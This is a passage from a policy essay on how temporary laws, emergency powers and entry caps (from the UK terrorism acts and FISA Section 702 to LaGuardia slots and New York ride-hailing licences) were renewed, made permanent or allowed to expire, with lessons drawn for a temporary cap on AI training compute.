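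In the second experiment, one group answered only whether they would approve the policy for six months, and 53 percent said yes. The other group first considered the policy with no time limit, which 53 percent also approved, and then a six-month version. Of the 91 people who had refused the open-ended policy, about ten (11 percent) accepted the shorter one. Motsenok and colleagues note that a shift of 11 percent could decide a close vote. But only 43 percent of this group approved the six-month version, because nearly 30 of the 101 people who had accepted the open-ended policy rejected the temporary one. They may have meant that six months was too short. A legislator who traded a permanent cap for a temporary one could lose votes in the same way.

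In the third experiment, 395 people saw all the options together. About 44 percent chose one of three temporary versions, 39 percent rejected the policy and 17.5 percent approved it permanently. Temporary approval was the most popular answer, but it also made up three of the five options. People who wanted a temporary policy mostly picked the shortest term available. The share choosing one year was 12.6 percent when the list included a six-month option and 32.5 percent when one year was the shortest term. People negotiating the term of an AI cap might therefore gain more from controlling which terms are offered than from arguing for a particular one.

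The first experiment also tested renewal. Some participants read that the policy was new, and others that it had been in force for six months to five years. Approval was 59 percent for a new policy and 75 percent for an existing one. Six months in force raised approval almost as much as five years did. Participants were not told whether the policy had worked, though some may have assumed it had because somebody was proposing to extend it.

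In *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019) argue against making a law temporary merely to win agreement. The renewal result gives opponents of a restriction a reason to agree. They accept a temporary version because they expect a fair second vote, but by then the restriction is familiar and the vote is harder to win than the first would have been. In Oh's bargaining model, the expiry date gives opponents an advantage. The experiment suggests that public opinion helps supporters instead, but it cannot show which effect is larger in a legislature.

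### What sunset reviews have achieved

Supporters of state sunset laws usually argue that the laws save money. Baugus and Bose cite a Nevada legislative study that put Texas's savings over the 27 years to 2009 at about $784 million, against $29 million spent on reviews, or $27 for every dollar spent. The Knee Regulatory Research Center gives a later figure of $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar. Such figures depend on estimates of what the state would have spent without the changes, which nobody can observe directly. Jonathan Waller's 2009 dissertation found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than other states, but the difference was not statistically significant.

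Sunset provisions may have more effect on the volume of rules than on budgets. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a study of all fifty states published in *Public Finance Review*, compared several procedures for restraining regulation and found sunset provisions the most effective at lowering its overall level. It found only limited evidence that review by a legislative body or an independent agency reduced new regulation. This suggests that the prospect of termination restrains regulation more than review does, although legislatures that dislike regulation may be the most likely to adopt sunset provisions.

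The largest claims concern economic growth. Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, a study that the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* published in 2025 and whose data they released the following year, used state records from the early 1960s to the early 2020s. Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in income in states that adopted sunset laws with the change elsewhere:

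effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before).

If income per person rose by $6,000 in the adopting states and $4,000 in the others, the estimated effect would be $2,000. States adopted sunset laws in different years, so Quandt and Jones used a version of the method that allows for staggered adoption. The estimate is valid only if incomes in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the laws. A state that adopted a sunset law just before an oil boom, for example, would show a large gain not caused by agency reviews.

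Their estimate is an increase of $14,000 per person, or 59.8 percent. In a brief for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt gives a much lower figure from the same study, about $9,000, or 27 percent, within ten years of adoption. *New Research*, from the Cicero Institute, where Quandt is chief economist, gives a range of 27 to 60 percent. Even 27 percent over ten years would mean about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year, which would more than double the usual growth of American incomes. Reviews that close around a tenth of the boards they examine seem unlikely to have so large an effect. Quandt reports that the average effect shrinks meaningfully when the comparison excludes poorly matched states, and that some groups of adopting states show negative effects. Other differences between the states therefore probably explain most of the headline effect.

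Quandt and Jones also used synthetic controls, which compare one state with a weighted mixture of other states that had followed a similar path before the law. Only Tennessee showed a robust gain, of about $3,000 per person. Since 1991 its administrative rules have expired within a year unless the legislature renews them. New Hampshire and Utah, which also put expiry dates on rules, showed gains that could be due to chance. The Tennessee result fits the view that expiry dates have more effect when terms are short and the legislature has to vote on each renewal, but one state is weak support for a general conclusion.

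Quandt expects most of the benefit to come early, and the estimated gains taper off about five years after adoption. The first round of reviews removes a backlog of useless agencies and rules. Later rounds find less to remove, and agencies learn how to survive them. In a 1990 survey of the states cited by Underhill and Ayres, Richard Kearney found that twelve had discontinued their sunset reviews. The reasons included the money and time required, intensive lobbying, little citizen participation and fewer terminations than legislators had expected.

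### Carrying the findings over to a compute cap

Relying on the state termination rates would probably lead us to overestimate how often legislators would renew a compute cap. Many of the bodies in those reviews are licensing boards, which incumbents have a reason to defend, whereas most developers under a cap would want it to lapse. The rates would be a better guide to whether legislators would renew an AI licensing agency. The Israeli result covers temporary laws of every kind, not just licensing, but without separate figures for restrictions on business, it shows only that temporary laws commonly lapse.

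State reviewers also have an easier job than legislators reviewing a compute cap would. They can study years of complaints, financial audits and licensing data, in occupations that change slowly. After five years under a cap, legislators would be judging a limit written for an earlier generation of models. If no disaster had occurred, some would credit the cap and others would conclude that the danger had been small, and the evidence might not show who was right.

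Legislatures' difficulty in sustaining serious reviews is more likely to carry over to AI, because it comes from the legislatures and not from the industry under review. Baugus and Bose estimate that a single review can take several hundred to several thousand hours. A review of frontier AI would also need scarce technical experts, many of whom work for the companies under the cap. A legislature that stopped funding such reviews would still have to vote by the expiry date, but with little evidence.

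Public preference for rules already in force could also extend to compute caps, since it appeared after only six months and without evidence that the policy worked. A cap with a short first term might then gain almost as much support as one with a long first term. But a compute cap would impose costs on well-funded companies, which could campaign against it throughout the term. Participants in the Israeli experiment heard from no such opponents.

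The experiments did not test the kind of ending that many AI proposals use. Underhill and Ayres tested a conditional clause that ends a law unless an agency certifies its success. They note that a favourable finding could either keep the law in force automatically or only allow the legislature to vote on renewal. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the opposite default, with limits that stay until researchers can show that advanced AI is safe to build. Opponents who would accept a cap that ends unless it is shown to work every five years may not accept one that lasts until someone proves it unnecessary.

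## Emergency powers that were meant to be temporary

Emergency powers give a government authority it would not normally have, for as long as a crisis lasts. Legislatures often grant them within days and attach an expiry date to make up for the haste. Gersen expected legislators to decide better in a second vote because the alarm would have faded. The results have been mixed, and have depended largely on whether the officials who used a power still wanted it and whether they needed anyone's consent to keep it.

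### British and French terrorism laws

The UK Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act on 29 November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Act let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers bar people from entering Britain, according to Quill Project's *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Bill*. The powers were due to end after six months, but Parliament kept them for 26 years by renewing them repeatedly and passing replacement Acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The 1989 Act had no final end date but still needed a vote every year to stay in force.

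That vote could be a formality. The last one came at the end of the sitting of 15 March 2000, after members had spent more than nine hours on a permanent replacement. According to Hansard (2000), the renewal debate opened at 2.01 a.m., the final speech began at 2.18, and the House of Commons approved the renewal without a recorded vote. Members could accept or reject the renewal order but not amend it. Simon Hughes, a Liberal Democrat, described the alternative to renewal as "a few months with nothing at all".

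Members did have a yearly report from an independent reviewer, John Rowe, on how the authorities had used the Act. Rowe's report showed that nobody had used the powers Parliament added in 1998, and Hughes asked whether they were still necessary. Jack Straw, the Home Secretary, replied that an unused power might still deter terrorists. If legislators accept that argument, lack of use is no longer a reason to let a power lapse. Renewal did bring one important change, when the Labour government gave up ministers' power to ban people from part of the country. Labour had voted against earlier renewals partly because of that power.

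Parliament wrote the Act to deal with the Irish Republican Army (IRA), but 87 of the 99 people police detained under it in 1999 were held over international terrorism. The original danger also remained, as terrorist violence killed seven people in Northern Ireland that year and the main paramilitary groups had not disarmed. The Terrorism Act 2000 made most of the powers permanent and extended them to terrorism of every kind. It kept the annual report but dropped the annual vote, except for some measures that applied only to Northern Ireland and had a five-year limit. This ratchet was not inevitable. A similar law from 1939, passed in response to an earlier IRA campaign, expired in 1953, according to WordDisk's *Prevention of Terrorism Act (Northern Ireland)*.

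France made the same change in under six years. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency after the attacks of 13 November 2015 killed 130 people in and around Paris. Parliament extended it six times, and it ended nearly two years later. The Conseil d’État (2021), France's highest administrative court, explained the delay by saying that the decision to end an emergency depends partly on how citizens see the danger and is harder when the threat could return at any time.

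A law of 30 October 2017 put four measures modelled on emergency powers into ordinary law just before the emergency ended. Officials could set up security zones, close places of worship, restrict the movements of individual suspects and search homes. Because these powers were new to ordinary law, Parliament required a yearly evaluation and set an end date of 31 December 2020, according to a later bill in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house.

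When that date approached, the Covid-19 epidemic had disrupted the parliamentary timetable. A committee report to the Assemblée nationale said a full debate would be difficult, and deputies extended the measures only to 31 July 2021. A committee then examined how officials had used them, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 40* (2020) records, and the government published an impact study. Parliament held its final vote on 22 July. Article 1 of the Journal officiel's *LOI no 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021* (2021) repealed the end date one day before the measures were due to expire.

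French legislators had more time and information than British members had at two in the morning. They also used a short extension to make time for the debate they had missed. But according to a report from the Sénat, the upper house, deputies and senators had agreed the measures were useful since they began discussing the first extension. The review therefore met the formal requirements of deliberate renewal, but its result was hardly in doubt.

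### American surveillance powers

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set 16 of its surveillance sections to expire at the end of 2005. After hearings and two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It set a new expiry date for the section allowing wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and for section 215, which let investigators demand business records. A 2004 power to monitor suspected foreign terrorists with no known link to a terrorist group was set to expire at the same time.

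Congress extended these three powers repeatedly, sometimes within hours of the deadline. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was using section 215 to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The next expiry date gave critics a chance to insist on a change. The powers lapsed for about a day in June 2015, and Congress then restored them in a law that banned this bulk collection.

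All three powers lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills, President Trump threatened a veto, and the chambers never agreed on one version. Investigators could still use the old powers in cases that had begun before the lapse. The NSA had also stopped its remaining phone-records programme in 2019, so the agencies had less to lose than in 2015. Oh's bargaining model predicts this kind of result, in which a law ends because someone who can block renewal can tolerate the fallback.

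Congress authorised a larger programme in 2008, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and has renewed it several times. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The programme had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect messages between those targets and Americans, which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search without a warrant.

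Earlier renewals changed the programme. In 2024 Congress wrote into law the FBI's internal rules for approving searches for Americans' data. The number of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The statute probably explains only part of the fall, because the FBI already had these rules before they became legal requirements.

The programme was set to expire again on 20 April 2026. House leaders could not pass a five-year renewal or the 18-month one that Trump wanted, so Congress extended the programme to 30 April (Michigan Public, 2026). On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal. That bill would have increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written statements for searches involving Americans (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The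 next day Congress instead extended the programme for another 45 days.

On 11 June the House rejected a proposal to extend Section 702 to 2 July. The proposal needed a two-thirds majority but failed by 198 votes to 218, with 19 Republicans opposed (Deseret News, 2026). The law lapsed the following day, for the first time since 2008.

The law lapsed because many legislators wanted a warrant requirement and many Democrats turned against renewal when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, as acting director of national intelligence. Even John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, told reporters "We don't need a weaponized DNI" (McDaniel 2026). Legislators had not decided that the surveillance was no longer useful, but because the law was temporary, they could object to the person who would use the power as well as to the power itself.

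Congress had spent two months on the question, but its review had weaknesses. The privacy group EPIC (2026) blamed Republican leaders for refusing to allow floor votes on meaningful reforms. Legislators who wanted the programme with a warrant rule therefore had to either accept it without one or let it lapse. The public also lacked an important document, the latest court order on the programme. Two senior senators had asked the administration in April to publish it within 15 days, but it had still not appeared in December.

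The lapse had little immediate effect. Under the 2008 law, orders already in force last until their own expiry dates. A special court had approved the surveillance for a year in March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). EPIC pointed out before the lapse that collection would continue. This probably made renewal harder, because members of Congress could vote no without immediately stopping any surveillance.

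The law was still lapsed in early December 2026. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees and several Republicans wanted to restore it before the new Congress met in January, possibly through the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Representative Jim Himes warning that early 2027 would produce "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Both men expected the election to change the law, although the foreign threat had not changed since October.

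### Emergencies that a president can renew alone

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was supposed to stop American emergencies from continuing indefinitely. A declaration ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, neither check works well because presidents renew emergencies routinely and Congress has almost never held the six-monthly votes.

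Congress could originally end an emergency by a simple majority vote in both chambers. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that kind of procedure unconstitutional, so a resolution to end an emergency now goes to the president, who can veto it. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they could not override him. A president who wants to keep an emergency needs the support of just over a third of the members voting in either chamber.

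The Preamble counted 48 active emergencies in 2025. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, when President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), Trump extended the emergency into its 48th year. The notice gives two brief reasons, that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out their 1981 agreements. It does not assess whether the measures work.

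Presidents do end some emergencies. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 30 that presidents declared between November 1979 and January 2001. By mid-2026, presidents had revoked 22 of them, though in at least four cases a new emergency replaced the old one. Six were still in force, one had expired after a similar emergency replaced it, and no president seems to have either renewed or ended the last one. The emergencies over Nicaragua and South Africa ended after five or six years, when politics in those countries had changed. Presidents can end an emergency when there is a visible reason to do so, but nothing in the procedure forces anyone to look for one.

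Routine renewal can also go wrong by accident. A separate Iran emergency from 1995 technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House issued the renewal notice late. In Britain, Straw had to assure the Commons in 2000 that the renewal included a part of the terrorism law that officials had left out the year before.

### Pandemic powers that ended

The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 became law on 25 March 2020 after only a few days in Parliament, and most of its temporary powers had a two-year limit. The Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep them. It approved them by 330 to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a recorded vote in October 2021. Members could not use these votes to remove individual powers, but ministers could end individual powers early and did so for some. Most of the remaining temporary powers expired in March 2022. Ministers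 extended a few provisions for up to six months, including some on remote court hearings, which Parliament then replaced with permanent rules.

The Coronavirus Act is a good example of expiry but a weaker example of the state giving up power. Ministers had imposed England's lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health law, which remains in force. The Act's power to detain people who might be infectious was rarely used properly, and prosecutors who reviewed the first 44 charges under the Act found that all were wrong.

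France took longer to end its emergency powers. Its parliament created a state of health emergency on 23 March 2020, with a legal framework due to expire on 1 April 2021. A law printed in Journal officiel (2021) moved that date to 31 December 2021. In a bill in the Assemblée nationale, the government then proposed looser rules for leaving the emergency, to run from 2 June to 31 October 2021, so that it could lift restrictions gradually and still respond if infections rose. Parliament extended the rules again, and they ended on 31 July 2022, about 28 months after the emergency began.

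Both governments had their own reasons to stop. Vaccines and milder infections had visibly reduced the danger, and restrictions had burdened voters and businesses heavily. No permanent agency depended on lockdowns for its work. Counterterrorism police and intelligence services, by contrast, remain in place between attacks and can always argue that their powers have prevented further attacks.

### How far the comparison applies to AI limits

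| Measure | Planned first term | Actual length | Who wanted to keep or end it | Practical effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK terrorism powers of 1974 | Six months | 26 years, then a permanent law | Governments of both parties kept them; Labour opposed renewals while out of office | Police detained 99 people in 1999 | Ratchet |
| French measures of 2017 | About three years | Permanent since 2021 | The government and most of both chambers kept them; civil liberties groups objected | Security zones, closures, restrictions and searches | Review in form, close to a ratchet |
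| Expiring PATRIOT Act sections | About four years | 14 permanent; two lasted over 18 years | Security agencies wanted them; privacy advocates in both parties sought limits | Wiretaps and, until 2015, bulk phone records | Deliberate renewal, then expiry for two |
| Section 702 | About four and a half years | Nearly 18 years | Intelligence agencies want it back; reformers want a warrant rule | About 350,000 targets in 2025 | Lapsed, with collection until March 2027 |
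| US emergency over Iran | One year | 47 years so far | Every president has kept it | Blocks Iranian government property | Ratchet |
| UK Coronavirus Act | Two years | Two years, with a few parts slightly longer | Ministers kept it, then let it go; civil liberties groups wanted it to end sooner | Limited, since lockdowns used another law | Mostly expiry |
| French health emergency | About one year for the framework | About 28 months with the exit rules | The government extended it, then ended it | Restrictions on movement and gatherings | Renewed, then ended |

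A limit on AI resembles a terrorism law more than a pandemic law in that no figure would show that the danger had passed. During the pandemic, everyone could see infections and deaths fall. Officials who certified that advanced AI had become safe would risk blame if they were wrong, but nobody would blame them personally for extending the limit for another year.

The political interests are very different, however. Most of these measures give power to the state, and the people they harm are numerous, scattered and often unaware of it. Someone whose messages the FBI has searched will rarely find out. The government knows what it would lose if the powers lapsed, and says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. Civil liberties groups can organise against renewal, but the officials they oppose hold the secret evidence.

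A compute cap would reverse this, because its costs would fall on a few wealthy companies and its benefits would be spread across everyone. Security agencies might join the companies in opposing renewal if they thought the cap was helping a rival country. If legislators have to vote to keep a cap, it is therefore less likely to become permanent than the survival of emergency powers suggests.

American sanctions show that temporary restrictions can last even when they cost companies money. The 1995 Iran emergency restricts American involvement in developing Iranian oil, and presidents have renewed it for three decades. Presidents also used emergency declarations to keep export controls in force when the law behind them lapsed. The latest of these declarations dates from August 2001, and Trump renewed it in August 2025, seven years after Congress passed a permanent export-control law. An AI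 cap that a president could renew alone would be much harder for companies to defeat than one that needed a vote in Congress, as long as the president wanted to keep it.

Emergency powers are a closer precedent for the powers used to enforce a cap on AI training than for the cap itself. An AI law might let officials inspect data centres, track chips and demand companies' records. Security agencies could find those powers useful for other purposes and defend them when the law came up for renewal, even if developers got the cap lifted.

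## Temporary caps on entry and capacity in other industries

When a government limits how many firms, vehicles or flights a market can hold, companies already in the market may want to keep the cap, because they face fewer rivals and a permit they received free can become worth millions of dollars. American regulators have imposed several such caps as short-term measures. Most lasted far longer than planned, partly because they protected incumbents and partly because some of the original problems persisted.

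### Television licences

In September 1948 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, stopped processing applications for new television stations. It had more applicants than channels, according to *UHF Television and the FCC* (1962), and needed a new plan for dividing channels among cities. Officials expected this to take a few months, but it took three and a half years, as Time's *Radio & TV* reported. During that time the FCC and the industry dealt with colour television, wartime shortages and the lack of channels.

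Companies that already held permits could finish building their stations. By the end of the freeze, 108 stations were on the air, half the country had no television, and most cities with television had only one station. Owners could not sell a licence separately from its station, so there is no price for the permit alone. But advertisers in a one-station city had no other local station to buy television time from, and Americans were buying millions of television sets.

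The FCC's chairman predicted in 1951 that the freeze would end within six months, according to Time. That June the commission postponed a partial lifting because of legal and technical objections, which Television Digest (1951) reprinted. Commissioner Robert Jones dissented from an interim step later that summer, complaining in Television Digest that "after 3 years of freeze, the first to benefit are the existing stations."

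The FCC's *Sixth Report and Order* (1952) ended the freeze and assigned channels for 2,053 stations in 1,291 communities. More than 400 stations were on the air by 1956, so the freeze did not close the market permanently.

The early stations still kept an advantage. They all had VHF channels, while about 70 percent of the channels in the new table were UHF, which hardly any existing set could receive without a converter. Many UHF stations failed in the 1950s. DuMont, a fourth national network, could not find enough local stations to carry its programmes and closed in 1956. The FCC's decision to mix VHF and UHF channels in the same cities caused much of this damage, but the freeze made it worse because viewers bought around 15 million sets before the new stations could start.

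### Flights at New York's airports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the High Density Rule in December 1968. It required airlines to have a reservation, called a slot, for each take-off and landing at five crowded airports. The FAA planned to keep the rule for about six months of 1969, but extended it and then removed the end date in 1973. The rule applied at New York's Kennedy (JFK) and LaGuardia airports until 1 January 2007, the end date Congress had set.

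Airlines at JFK then added flights and moved others to popular hours, until schedules exceeded what the airport could handle and delays became severe. The FAA responded in January 2008 with a new temporary cap, now 81 scheduled flights an hour, according to the Federal Register's *Operating Limitations at New York's John F. Kennedy International Airport* (2026). The FAA had issued a temporary order for LaGuardia days before the old rule ended. In June 2026 it extended both caps to 28 October 2028. This was the tenth extension at LaGuardia, where the temporary order will have lasted almost 22 years by that date.

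JFK's experience shows that the caps serve a purpose, but the way the FAA distributes the slots is harder to justify. It gave the LaGuardia slots free to the airlines that held them under the old rule, and those airlines can lease or trade them for any payment while the order lasts. In 2009 the agency cut the hourly limit from 75 to 71 but took no slots away. It retires only slots that airlines return or lose by not using them, so most hours still have between 72 and 75 slots, according to the Federal Register's *Operating Limitations at New York LaGuardia Airport* (2026).

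In 2011, WestJet paid $17.6 million for eight pairs of slots at LaGuardia, and JetBlue paid $32 million for another eight. Regulators had made Delta and US Airways give up these slots as a condition of a swap between them. JetBlue paid $4 million per pair for the right to one daily arrival and departure, under an order that was due to expire in about two years.

The price makes more sense if JetBlue expected the order to continue. At a discount factor δ of 0.9, a permanent pair bought for $4 million has to earn $400,000 a year to break even. If it carries 200 people a day, that is about $5 a passenger. A pair that lasts only two years has to earn $2.1 million a year, or about $29 a passenger.

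Once permits change hands at such prices, ending the limit becomes harder. The original holder received a windfall, but the buyer paid for that gain in advance and may earn only an ordinary profit. If the limit ends, the buyer loses the whole investment. Economists call this the transitional gains trap.

LaGuardia's incumbent airlines also helped stop a replacement for the temporary order. In October 2008 the FAA published a permanent rule that would have auctioned some of the slots. The airlines' trade association and others challenged the rule in court, an appeals court put it on hold, and the FAA withdrew it. The temporary order, which left the slots with their holders, stayed in force.

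Later renewals have involved little review. The FAA did not invite public comment on the 2026 extensions, partly because the terms were already "familiar to scheduled carriers". It is still considering a permanent rule. New airlines continue to ask for slots at JFK, while existing holders do not always have to use theirs. An airline normally loses a slot that it uses less than 80 percent of the time, but the FAA relaxed this requirement because of a shortage of air traffic controllers (*Staffing-Related Relief Concerning Operations at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport*, 2025). The relief now runs to 30 October 2027 (Losanno, *FAA Extends New York Airport Slot Relief Through 2027*).

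The FAA can loosen a cap when it wants to. Its *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport* (2025) records that it limited Newark to 68 flights an hour in June 2025 and raised the limit to 72 that autumn. LaGuardia's cap is not clearly a ratchet, because the runways are still too small for the demand, but the incumbent airlines' hold on the slots is much closer to one.

### Hospitals owned by doctors

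American law generally bars doctors from referring patients to businesses they own if Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, will pay the bill. Doctors could avoid the ban by owning a share of a whole hospital. In the early 2000s they opened a growing number of hospitals that specialised in heart care, orthopaedics or surgery, and general hospitals complained of losing their most profitable patients.

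In 2003 Congress closed this exception to specialty hospitals for 18 months, according to *Specialty Hospital Issues* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Hospitals operating or under development before 18 November 2003 could carry on, according to Mondaq's *Expiration of Specialty Hospital Moratorium*.

The moratorium expired on schedule on 8 June 2005, although CMS delayed new approvals while it wrote rules, according to *Specialty hospitals can expect federal scrutiny* in Dermatology Times. Members of Congress proposed new limits in 2007 and 2008 without success. In 2010 the Affordable Care Act imposed a broader limit with no end date. It covers every kind of physician-owned hospital and exempts only those that had physician owners by 23 March 2010 and a Medicare agreement by the end of that year, according to Garner Health. The exempt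 hospitals can expand only in narrow circumstances.

Two national hospital associations lobbied for the 2010 law, arguing that doctors picked the easiest patients and ordered unnecessary treatment. The newsletter Workweek (2023) summarises government studies that found no financial harm to community hospitals, and better care and efficiency at the physician-owned ones. But some specialised heart hospitals treated patients who were less ill, which supports part of the associations' complaint and makes the quality comparison less reliable.

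The restriction was still in force in November 2026. Senator James Lankford has introduced a bill to loosen it in every Congress since 2017 (Church, 2026, *Lifting the Ban on Physician-Owned Hospitals with Senator James Lankford*). The latest version would allow new physician-owned hospitals only if they were more than 35 miles from the nearest existing hospital. Hospital groups oppose the change, and budget rules help them. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2010 that the ban would save about $500 million over ten years, so a repeal bill may count as new spending.

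The moratorium expired on schedule, but that did not settle the matter. General hospitals still had the same interest, and a large health bill gave them another opportunity five years later. The exempt hospitals were protected from new rivals of their own kind but were largely unable to grow.

### Ride-hailing licences in New York

New York City was limiting the number of yellow taxis long before it capped ride-hailing. By 2014, the licence for a yellow taxi, called a medallion, sold for around $1 million, and many drivers borrowed heavily to buy one. Uber and Lyft drivers used a different licence, which the city did not yet cap, and medallion prices collapsed as the number of these drivers grew. Legal Planet's *NYC's Cap on Uber and Lyft Is an Important Step for Cities* (2018) links the financial pressure to a series of suicides by taxi drivers.

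Uber defeated a proposed cap in New York City in 2015 with a campaign against the mayor, according to WRAL. Three years later, New York City Council's *Local Law 147 of 2018* (2018), which unions supported, stopped the city from issuing new for-hire vehicle licences for 12 months. The law exempted wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and vehicles that already had a licence kept it. Uber and Lyft objected again, and Lyft officials predicted in Auto Rental News that there would be at least 25 percent fewer drivers.

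The law let the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission decide what would happen after the first year. In August 2019 the commission extended the freeze with no end date and required itself to review the numbers every six months from 2020, according to its *February 2021 FHV License Review Report and Determination*. Smart Cities Dive noted that the extension should help existing drivers by limiting competition. Driver groups were split, and in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *NYC Extends Cap on Uber and Lyft Vehicles*, the Independent Drivers Guild asked the commission to delay its vote until the effects were clearer.

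More than eight years after the freeze began, only wheelchair-accessible vehicles can normally get a new licence. The city had 103,618 licensed for-hire vehicles in February 2026, 14 percent fewer than in August 2019, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026). Passengers have not obviously suffered, since the average wait in January 2026 was 5.4 minutes, within its range since 2018, and Uber and Lyft trips had risen 4.9 percent in a year. The commission does not report fares, so it is unclear from its review whether passengers pay more because of the freeze.

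Some of the cost falls on drivers who do not own a licensed car. In New York City's *Driver Survey Summary*, one driver says renting one costs $3,000 a month, and another says their own licence would bring long-term relief. Others ask the city to issue no more licences because, they say, there are already too many drivers.

The city briefly reopened entry to electric vehicles in 2023. It received about 9,700 applications and issued about 8,100 licences, 93 percent of them to individual drivers. The taxi commissioner told the city council that the new cars had not significantly reduced the share of time drivers spent with passengers, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Implementation and impact of the Green Rides EV for-hire vehicle license program* (2024). The opening ended after a taxi drivers' group sued to stop it.

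The commission's reviews contain far more evidence than the FAA's notices. They examine drivers' pay, congestion and waiting times, and the commission could in principle decide to issue more licences. But two of the original problems now have other remedies. The city set minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers in 2019, and drivers have paid a congestion toll in central Manhattan since January 2025. The commission discusses both measures but doesn't ask whether they make the freeze unnecessary, so the case has moved from deliberate renewal towards a ratchet.

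### A moratorium that ended and came back

In July 2013 the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) stopped enrolling new home-health agencies around Miami and Chicago, where there were unusually many agencies and many fraud cases. The moratorium lasted six months at a time, and CMS extended it ten times. By 2016 it covered all of Florida, Illinois, Michigan and Texas. CMS let it lapse on 30 January 2019, after five and a half years.

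CMS said at the time that its moratorium on Medicare enrollment by home health agencies was a temporary tool and that newer safeguards would serve the same purpose, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Two Recent Developments Are Easing Restrictions on Licensure and Transactions*. Mintz's *As CMS Lifts HHA Medicare Provider Enrollment Moratorium, States Continue to Limit* (2019) noted that some states kept their own limits on licences, so entry remained restricted there.

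No rush of new agencies followed in the two states with published figures. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of agencies fell from 485 to 361 in Michigan and from 2,269 to 1,893 in Texas, according to CMS's *Medicare, Medicaid, and Children's Health Insurance Programs* (2026). Los Angeles County has had more than 1,000 new agencies since 2019, but it was never under the moratorium, so the lapse had no direct effect there.

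CMS nevertheless cited Los Angeles when it imposed a nationwide freeze on 13 May 2026. It argued that fraud moves wherever enrolment is open, and that under the earlier moratorium some agencies had opened just outside the boundary to serve patients inside it. The new freeze kept out about 250 home-health agencies and 50 hospices in its first five months, according to Wolfson's *CMS Official Says Hospice, Home Health Moratoria Proving Effective* (2026).

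Established agencies did not welcome this protection, because the freeze also stopped them from opening new branches. In *CMS Announces Nationwide Freeze on New Home Health and Hospice Medicare Enrollments*, the Home Care Alliance of Massachusetts supported action against fraud but warned that the freeze could block legitimate expansion and changes of ownership. In October the national trade body asked CMS to replace broad freezes with targeted measures.

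CMS extended the freeze in November for another six months (LaPointe, 2026, *Medicare can’t add new home health, hospice facilities for 6 more months*), but it let enrolled agencies open branches again while still excluding newcomers. The trade body praised the decision for "distinguishing between new entrants and established providers" (Wolfson, 2026, *CMS Extends Home Health, Hospice Moratoria for 6 Months*). Incumbents had criticised the freeze, but within six months it had come to protect them.

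### What separates the cases

| Measure | Planned first term | Actual length | Who wanted to keep or end it | Practical effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television freeze | A few months | Three and a half years | Applicants wanted it to end; existing stations gained from it | 108 stations on the air | Ended with new rules |
| High Density Rule at JFK and LaGuardia | About six months | Over 37 years | The FAA kept it; Congress ended it | Hourly limits on flights | Replaced by new caps |
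| LaGuardia order | Until a permanent rule | Nearly 20 years so far | The FAA kept it; incumbents fought the replacement | 71 scheduled flights an hour, plus older slots | Ratchet in who holds the slots |
| Specialty hospital moratorium | 18 months | 18 months, then a permanent limit from 2010 | Hospital associations wanted limits; doctors opposed them | Almost no new physician-owned hospitals since 2010 | Expiry, then a ratchet |
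| New York ride-hailing freeze | 12 months | Over eight years so far | Unions and many drivers supported it; Uber and Lyft opposed it | 14 percent fewer vehicles than in 2019 | Renewal, close to a ratchet |
| Home-health moratorium of 2013 | Six months | Five and a half years | CMS extended it, then ended it | No new agencies in four states by 2016 | Deliberate renewal, then ended |

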